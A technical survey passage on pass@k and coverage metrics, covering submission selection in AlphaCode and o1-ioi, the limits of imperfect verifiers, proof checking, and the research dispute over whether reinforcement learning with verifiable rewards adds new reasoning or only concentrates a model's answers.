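AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and had to reduce them to ten. It first ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99%. Tens of thousands could remain, many of them equivalent. A second model generated new inputs, and the system grouped programs that behaved identically on them, then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. On the validation problems, 10@k rose from 21.0% with a thousand samples to 34.2% with a million. Pass@k kept rising steadily, while growth in 10@k began to slow.

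In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% when limited to ten submissions per problem, and used an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Without the limit, it ranked in the top 48.8% but used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Both rankings include the contests' penalties for wrong submissions.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, allows 50 submissions per problem. It divides each problem into subtasks and counts the best score on each, so a failed submission uses up one of the 50 but doesn't lower the score. This makes IOI scoring close to a coverage metric with k = 50. The ICPC, a university contest, is slightly stricter. It adds a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission to a problem the team eventually solves, but penalties only affect the ranking of teams that have solved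 the same number of problems.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports scores on the six problems of the 2024 IOI under normal and relaxed limits. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, selected with its own tests and a scoring model | 50 | 213 |
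| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, samples with the most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi had already produced enough correct code for a gold medal, but with 50 submissions it finished around the middle of the field. Its elaborate selection gained 57 points over random choice, out of a possible 206. o3 did far better with a crude selection rule. It was a stronger model, and it had also learned to test its programs before finishing a sample, so some of the selection happened inside each attempt.

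The gap was still large a year later. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, for the 2025 problems. They compared several ways of choosing the 50 submissions:

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
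| Random | 300.10 |
| Vote on the programs' outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament between groups | 446.75 |

Starting with the largest group, the rule that had worked best for AlphaCode, was no better than chance because correct programs were rare on these problems and the largest groups were often wrong. In the tournament, the model compared one program from each group with programs from ten other randomly chosen groups, and the system ranked the groups by wins, which was enough for a gold medal. As the number of samples grew from 50 to 5,000, the tournament's score rose from 332.27 to 446.75, but the score without a submission limit rose faster. On 4 of the 39 subtasks, the best program wasn't in any of the 50 top-ranked groups.

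Much of the same team repeated the exercise with newer models. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report these scores on the 2025 problems:

| Model | One sample | 10 chosen from up to 200 | All of 200 samples | Five rounds of 10, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 360.6 | 461 | 468.2 |
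| Ultra-CC | 304 | 343.9 | 505 | 502.0 |

Choosing ten programs without feedback left a gap of about 100 points for the smaller model and 161 for the larger one. Ultra-CC had the better samples but did worse after selection. The last column gives results when the contest's scores guide the search. After each round of ten submissions, the models received feedback on which subtasks they had solved and wrote up to 200 new programs. Five rounds used all 50 permitted submissions and roughly matched the score of 200 unselected ones. The models also wrote up to five times as many programs, so selection alone doesn't explain the improvement. An adapted version of Ultra-CC scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems in an unofficial live run, 37 points above the best human contestant.

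### Verifiers that make mistakes

When a program can test samples, the obvious method is to keep sampling until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this method's accuracy has a ceiling if the program sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose 5% of a model's samples on a problem are correct and pass the tests, and 2% are wrong but also pass. The first sample to pass is then correct with probability 5/7, or about 71%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes, but it can't raise the probability that the first one to pass is correct.

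Across many problems, accuracy among the accepted answers falls as the budget grows. For example, a benchmark might have 50 easy problems, on which 50% of samples are correct, and 50 hard ones, on which 0.1% are. On both kinds, another 1% of samples are wrong but pass the tests. The system submits the first sample that passes, or nothing if none of K samples passes. The last column shows the score after deducting a point for each wrong submission.

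| K | Problems with a passing sample | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 6 | 53 | 49 | 4 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 83 | 52 | 31 | 21 |

After six attempts, the system has finished nearly all the easy problems, and it uses its remaining attempts on problems where a passing sample is ten times as likely to be wrong as right. A benchmark that graded the answers with the same faulty tests would give a pass@100 of 83%.

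Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real code. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem from each of several models, used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and then checked the programs that passed with a much larger set of tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests didn't check for. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For several of them, even an unlimited number of samples could not have matched the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. At higher penalties it was sometimes zero. In some model families the share of false passes rose much more slowly, for reasons the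 team couldn't identify, so the best number of attempts depends on the model as well as the tests.

Better tests allow more accurate selection. Li, Choi and colleagues estimated that in programming datasets from before AlphaCode, 30% to 60% of the problems a system appeared to solve were false positives. Their own dataset included many more tests, which reduced this to 4%. Tests can also reject correct programs, as Brown and colleagues found on 35 of 122 contest problems, but drawing more samples can often make up for this.

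### When one success is enough

Coverage is the right measure when answers can be reliably checked in actual use and failed attempts do little harm. Formal proof meets both conditions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The checker runs in a separate sandbox and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, adds no new axioms and passes a check from scratch by Lean's kernel.

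In August 2026, OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten came with Lean certificates, which let a computer check the results. Readers can therefore accept the results without knowing how many attempts failed, but that number matters for predicting whether Astra would solve the next problem.

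Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point by quoting the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not". Their benchmark therefore fixes the problems in advance and gives each system one run per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

Even an exact verifier checks a proof only against the formal statement. An earlier proof search covered 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of these problems used the word "density" without saying which kind. The system disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading is still open. A person has to decide whether a formal statement matches the intended question, but only once per problem, however many samples are drawn.

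Coverage is also useful for tests of hazardous skills, which AI laboratories report in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. An attacker who can run a program against a target learns immediately whether it worked, and needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts looks harmless on pass@1, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage can overstate the danger when failures harm the attacker's chances, for instance by alerting the defender, or when the attacker can't tell a working method from a plausible one. A dangerous laboratory procedure may take weeks to try, so the selection gap protects against its misuse in a way that it doesn't for software.

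In most mathematical research, people still do the checking. In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an agent that writes and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 conjectures that a database listed as open Erdős problems. AI screened the output, and experts then judged what was left. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the study counted 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions were apparently new, and Aletheia found the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the study with only four open problems solved autonomously. The survey warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches and some of the 700 were never really open.

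A proof checker can't determine whether a result is new or worth having. Another Erdős problem for which AI produced a proof turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Expert review also takes a lot of work. For the second round of First Proof, a test based on mathematicians' unpublished results, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. At that rate, a thousand samples for a single problem would need at least 2,000 reports. If one of 100 candidate proofs is correct and each takes a day to check, a mathematician checking them in random order will need about 50 days on average to find it. The share of candidates that are correct matters far more to that mathematician than whether there is a correct one among them.

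## The dispute over what reinforcement learning does to pass@k

RLVR makes each sample more likely to be correct, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues, who sampled models many times before and after RLVR. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. They concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones.

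### The 2025 experiments

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. They trained the vision model themselves.

| Task | Starting models | Training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo: GRPO on GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
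| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, and for the smaller model HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
| Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO on geometry problems with diagrams | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The code and vision models had other fine-tuning first, so for them "base model" means the model just before RLVR.

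Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for the coding models. The team drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC contests.

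On every mathematics benchmark, the base models overtook the RL-trained models once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many of them in physics, the 32B base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. The Oat-Zero and DAPO models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but still fell behind as k increased. The curves for code and vision had the same shape.

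For one pair of 7B models, the paper lists the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. A similar list for part of LiveCodeBench shows that the trained model solved one new problem but failed on four that the base model had solved.

The team then asked whether the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.5 means that the geometric average of the token probabilities was about two thirds. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses from each model and computed the perplexity of each response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar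 to the lowest among the base model's own responses.

This is weak evidence that the base model would produce the same solutions. It covers two problems, and perplexity is an average over the whole text, so it can stay low even if the base model would almost never take one decisive step. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. The solution's perplexity is then only about 1.4% higher than if the model had been certain of that token.

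### Six algorithms and longer training

To find out whether the result depended on the training algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. They also extended the GRPO run.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
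|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

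The team emphasised how little the algorithms differed. It defined a "sampling efficiency gap" as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved on its first attempt every problem the base model could solve in 256. The figures in the table give a gap of 41 to 45 points on Omni-MATH for all six algorithms. Some of it may be impossible to close, because the base model's pass@256 includes problems it answered correctly by luck.

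The same table weakens the claim that base models always score higher at large k. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six algorithms all had a higher pass@256 than the base model. On Omni-MATH, three of them were between one and five problems ahead. A clear loss appeared only with longer GRPO training, reaching 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, by step 450. At 128 problems per step, the model had by then gone through the same 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on those problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems. Much of what the model learned later in training therefore seems specific to the training problems.

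Changing other settings made little difference to the conclusion. Drawing 32 samples per training problem instead of 8 slightly raised pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap in pass@k.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation can give a model reasoning it lacked, while RLVR works only with what the model already produces.

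### From pass@k to reasoning ability

The paper's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pass@k at large k measures a model's reasoning boundary.
2. The base model has the higher pass@k at large k, so it has the wider boundary.
3. RLVR therefore adds no new reasoning.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A trained model could lose ten problems and gain five, which would lower its pass@k even though it had learned to solve new problems. The lists of solved problems and the perplexity test are meant to rule this out, but they cover few problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some problems the model had not solved in 256 samples became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved.

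It is also hard to say when a model has gained a new ability. Failing 1,024 times in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. A problem whose success rate rises from 0.01% to 10% looks newly solvable in such a test, although the base model would have solved it with enough attempts.

Greater reliability alone can also move the boundary. Suppose a solution takes 60 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 650,000 attempts, and its pass@1,024 is about 0.2%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, about 4.6% of attempts succeed and pass@1,024 is practically 100%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. Whether this counts as new reasoning depends on the definition. Yue and colleagues would have to count it,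 because they define the boundary by which problems a model solves, but they found that such gains rarely appeared in the models they tested.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k is least reliable as a measure of reasoning on tests with short numerical answers, such as AIME, where even random guessing scores well at large k. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right at least once but in under 5% of attempts.

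On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, the team removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without any working. Among the rest, the base model had a sound chain for 5 of the 6 hard problems that the team could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. On the vision problems, each model had a sound chain for 7 of 8. Removing the unsound cases would not put the trained model ahead on any of these sets, though the AIME and vision samples are very small.

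Yue and colleagues also point to their coding results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. That argument holds only to the extent that the tests are thorough. Other coding results differ: the paper on AceReason-Nemotron, another reasoning model, reports gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought") to exclude lucky answers. The metric gives credit for a problem only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts only the samples that meet both conditions. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B,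 to check each one three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was much smaller on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already found correct solutions within a few tries. On Minerva, training brought no improvement even on the stricter metric. They suggest this is because DAPO trained only on math problems with whole-number answers. The 32B base model's 9-point lead in the earlier study was also on Minerva, so lucky answers don't seem to explain that lead.

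One of their examples suggests that some "lucky" answers are remembered. An AIME 2024 problem asks for the probability that an octagon with randomly coloured red and blue corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The right counts are 28, 56 and 22, which also add up to 106, so the model's final answer was correct. Three wrong counts are unlikely to produce the right total by chance, so the model may have seen the answer in its training data. AIME 2025 took place after the base model's training data ended, so results on it are more convincing.

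The metric depends heavily on the judge, and Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges often miss errors. Three verdicts from one model also aren't independent, since it may make the same mistake each time. If the judge missed errors at random, the true gap would be larger than the measured one, because the base model has more bad solutions that could pass. But the instructions also tell the judge to count missing steps as errors, so a base model that writes short, untidy but sound solutions could lose credit for its style. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand, but they compared only one base model with its trained version, and they acknowledge both limitations.

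Their own training run also shows that RLVR does not remove bad reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those correct answers still came from flawed solutions, which earned the same reward as sound ones.

### How often the crossover appears

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether published crossovers could be due to chance. The test uses the difference between two models' pass@k on the same problems, and it counts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples and rise and fall together. The paper therefore calculates a single confidence band for the whole curve of differences.

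This test covered nine public models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the 2025 study, on 1,000 mathematics problems with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. The curves visibly crossed for all four SimpleRL-Zoo models, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7B model met the stricter criterion, but it did so narrowly and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models.

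The other crossovers may still be real. Differences at large k depend on a few problems, so a test needs very many problems to detect them. Chen Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples for each would miss a loss like the one seen in one of the 1.5B models about four times out of five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require 8,000 problems. AIME has 30, so a single problem can change pass@k by more than 3 points.

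The token limit can also create or hide a crossover. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models often write longer responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 1.5B base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its samples, while DeepScaleR, a model trained from it, did so in 12.2%, and no crossover appeared. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but the crossover could have been due to chance. At 32,000, where few responses were cut off, it was statistically significant. In a more extreme case, two models trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed far ahead of it up to k = 128, largely because the base model failed to finish 78% of its responses.

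Chen Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 samples per problem and a 32,000-token limit. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Significant crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
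| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The losses for the two smaller models are real but small compared with the gains at k = 1. The 7B models might still fall behind at larger k. In a separate experiment, Chen Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four ways with GRPO and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems up to k = 4,096. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. A version trained on written solutions instead of with GRPO stayed ahead of the base model throughout, much as distillation had in the 2025 study.

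*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026), another replication, examined how RLVR improves the first answer. It compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times, and the analysis divided the change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering before the tokens run out, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong all eight times, minus the loss from problems that only the starting model solved.

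With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The base models could often solve the same problems with a higher limit. On problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the base models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16 pairs where the base model already finished nearly all its responses in tests at the training length.

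Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Shan Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions. The method treats a problem as unsolvable after just eight failures, so it should find new abilities more easily than a test with hundreds of samples would. It still found few, which supports the view that RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more dependable. However, the main physics set contained only problems that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, could sometimes solve, which limited how much reach could appear there. A check on 671 unfiltered physics problems also found little reach.

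### Longer and more varied training

Many RLVR experiments are short and use only mathematics. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argued that earlier studies had stopped before their models could explore, and that longer training on more varied tasks can expand the reasoning boundary. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

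The later tests are less favourable to this argument. ProRL-1.5B had the largest gain at k = 1 in the table above but fell behind its base model by k = 128. Long training therefore didn't prevent a crossover on competition mathematics, though that test doesn't cover the other kinds of task ProRL trained on. When Shan Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics problems with the same 8,000-token limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing more answers.

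*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that RLVR mostly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may bring out new behaviour on tasks it can almost solve. On much harder tasks, every training sample fails, so there is no success to reward.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed their training around this edge. Each of their three rounds had the same steps:

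1. Sample every training problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Fine-tune the model on between 20 and 43 solutions written by a teacher model, for problems that it solves only rarely or not at all.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while still producing some correct samples.

They applied the curriculum to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, the number of test problems left unsolved after 256 samples fell from 538 to 350. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the original 538, so they must also have failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

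These gains don't refute the 2025 argument, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to widen the boundary. Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Their results therefore can't separate the teacher's contribution from reinforcement learning's.

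Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 problems at its first attempt, whereas the base models in Shan Yang's study, which included smaller Qwen3 models, were right on at least 85% of the MATH500 problems they finished. Many responses in the curriculum study may have exceeded the token limit or failed for some other reason unrelated to reasoning. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish responses. The effect of ordinary RLVR on pass@256 also ranged from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4 across models and tests, so its average of −0.5 is a poor guide to any one case.

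In some runs, reinforcement learning without a teacher raised pass@k at every k tested. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and two other algorithms, AGRO and their own GGPO. They tested the results on 1,506 mathematics problems:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
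| Base model | 19.2% | 38.6% | 47.4% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | 57.4% | 62.0% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| GGPO | 46.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

A test that stops at k = 32 can't rule out a later crossover. GRPO's lead shrinks from 23.3 points at k = 1 to 6.7 at k = 32, and from k = 4 it falls by about 3.6 points with each doubling of k. If that continued, the base model would catch up with GRPO at around k = 120 and with GGPO at about k = 250. These are rough extrapolations, and the curves could bend before then. The figures also come from one training run per algorithm, with responses limited to 2,048 tokens, so some of the base model's failures may again be unfinished answers.

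### One answer or a thousand

The loss at large k hardly matters to someone who reads a single answer. In the longest GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose from 10.2% to 28.3% while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. That reader gets a correct answer nearly three times as often. If the success rate on a problem falls from 0.5% to zero, the reader loses little, because the model almost never solved it before.

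Yue and colleagues don't dispute this. They chose pass@k to study what a model can do, and they say explicitly that they were not measuring practical usefulness. Their results answer the question of whether RLVR lets models teach themselves new strategies, as reinforcement learning did for programs that play Go. The results don't show that a company would serve its users better by releasing the base model.

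Even for someone who can check every sample, such as a researcher searching for a formal proof, the base model is better only beyond the crossover, and only if the extra samples are worth generating. In Zhang and Zhang's test, a single response from the GGPO model was correct more often than the base model produced at least one correct response in four. The loss of coverage can also matter to a developer who plans further training, because later reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on a problem the model no longer solves.

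### Much larger models

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues explain that most studies use models of that size or smaller because RLVR is expensive. The most capable commercial models are trained with far more computation, and their developers generally don't release the base models.

Results from such models show what the whole system can do, but not which stage of training made it possible. When a model proves an open conjecture and a proof checker accepts the proof, the model may have learned the necessary ideas in pretraining or from another model's solutions, and it may have found the proof through a long search with many attempts. Reinforcement learning could have supplied a new strategy or raised the success rate of an old one from one in a billion to one in a hundred.

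To separate these explanations, a developer would have to sample its own base model on the same problems, with the same tools and token limits, and count the successes at a large k. If the base model solved a problem even once in a hundred thousand attempts, reinforcement learning wasn't necessary to find that solution, though it might have been necessary to find it in a practical number of attempts. If the base model never solved the problem, its success rate could still be above zero but too small to detect. Outsiders can't run this test without the base model, so frontier results neither confirm nor refute the crossover found in smaller models.

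## Why reinforcement learning concentrates a model's answers

Whenever a base model's pass@k overtakes that of the model trained from it with RLVR, the trained model must have a lower success rate on at least some problems, even though RLVR rewards only correct answers. Researchers have attributed this to competition between strategies that suit different problems, rare correct answers that training never samples, and a general loss of randomness. These causes can operate together, but they suggest different remedies.

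### Strategies shared between problems

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes a language model as a fixed set of solution strategies. On each attempt the model picks a strategy at random, using the same probabilities, or weights, for every problem. Training changes only the weights. In an idealised version of RLVR with unlimited samples, it multiplies each strategy's weight by

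exp(τ × the strategy's average success over all problems)

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Here τ is the amount of training and has nothing to do with the threshold in Cover@τ.

Suppose strategy G always solves 90% of the problems and strategy H always solves the other 10%, and neither ever solves the other's. Their average success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so training multiplies the ratio of G's weight to H's by exp(0.8τ). If the weights start at 50/50, they reach 99/1 when τ is about 5.7.

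| Weights of G and H | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (base model) | 50% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| 75/25 | 70% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| 99/1 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Training to 99/1 raises pass@1 from 50% to 89% but lowers pass@8 from 99.6% to 90.8%. The trained model scores higher than the original up to k = 3 and lower from k = 4 onward. It is almost always right on G's problems, but it now solves H's problems in only 1% of attempts.

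Stopping at 75/25 would keep half of the possible gain in pass@1 and lower pass@8 by only 0.6 points. Liu studies such compromises by requiring every problem to keep a chosen fraction (here, one half) of its original success rate. As that fraction approaches 1, the gain in pass@1 disappears.

### When a gain must cost something

Liu calls a change in strategy weights a "free lunch" if it raises pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any problem. No free lunch exists if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Giving more weight to one strategy takes weight from another, which lowers the success rate on the problems that only the other can solve.

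Liu also proves that there is no free lunch if and only if we can give every problem a positive weight so that all the strategies score equally well. In the example, this means counting each of H's problems nine times. Pass@1 counts every problem once, so training on it favours G.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In one of Liu's examples, three strategies have these success rates:

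| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best on one problem. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% has success rates of 96%, 94% and 50% on the three problems. If it switches entirely to C, the rates become 96%, 96% and 100%, so average pass@1 rises from 80% to 97% and the success rate doesn't fall on any problem.

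The guarantee still holds if strategies solve problems outside their specialty, as long as this is very rare. If each of 100 strategies solves its own problems half the time, Liu's proof requires each one to solve the others' problems less than about 0.25% of the time. Nobody has measured whether a real model's strategies are this specialised.

A crossover may not occur even when some problem gets harder. To guarantee one, Liu also requires that the problems the base model finds hardest depend entirely on weak strategies, whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training then lowers the smallest success rate, which determines the comparison at very large k. In the G and H example, every problem starts at 50%, so H's problems tie for hardest, and H's average success of 10% is below the base model's 50%. If a strong strategy can also solve the hardest problems, there may be no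 crossover.

Liu bounds the number of crossovers using the share of problems that reach each success rate, which Cover@τ measures. Two models' pass@k curves cannot cross more often than their Cover@τ curves do. In the example, the trained model has fewer problems above any success-rate threshold between 1% and 50%, and more above any threshold between 50% and 99%. The Cover@τ curves cross once, so the pass@k curves can cross only once. Liu proves that the bound is tight and constructs cases with up to six crossings.

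An earlier theorem by Chen Yang and Jun Chen allows only one crossover but needs stronger assumptions. A problem's success rate after training must depend only on its rate before, and there must be a single break-even rate, where problems below it stay below and get no easier, and problems above it stay above and get no harder. Liu's bound needs neither assumption. The current version of Chen Yang's paper includes both the earlier theorem and the same general bound as Liu's.

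Liu's argument depends on problems sharing a policy. Liu proves that if each problem had its own policy, idealised training would never lower any success rate, so there would be no crossover. In the example, the model would then learn to use G on G's problems and H on H's, and would score 100% at every k. Real language models fall between these two cases, because they read the problem before choosing an approach but use the same parameters for all problems. Using one set of weights for every problem therefore probably exaggerates the conflict.

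The fixed set of strategies is a more serious limitation. Training multiplies the existing weights, so a strategy whose weight starts at zero stays at zero. Liu's model cannot represent learning a new strategy or getting better at carrying out an old one. Its conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve follows largely from this assumption, so that conclusion alone doesn't settle whether RLVR teaches anything new.

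### Problems that were equally hard before training

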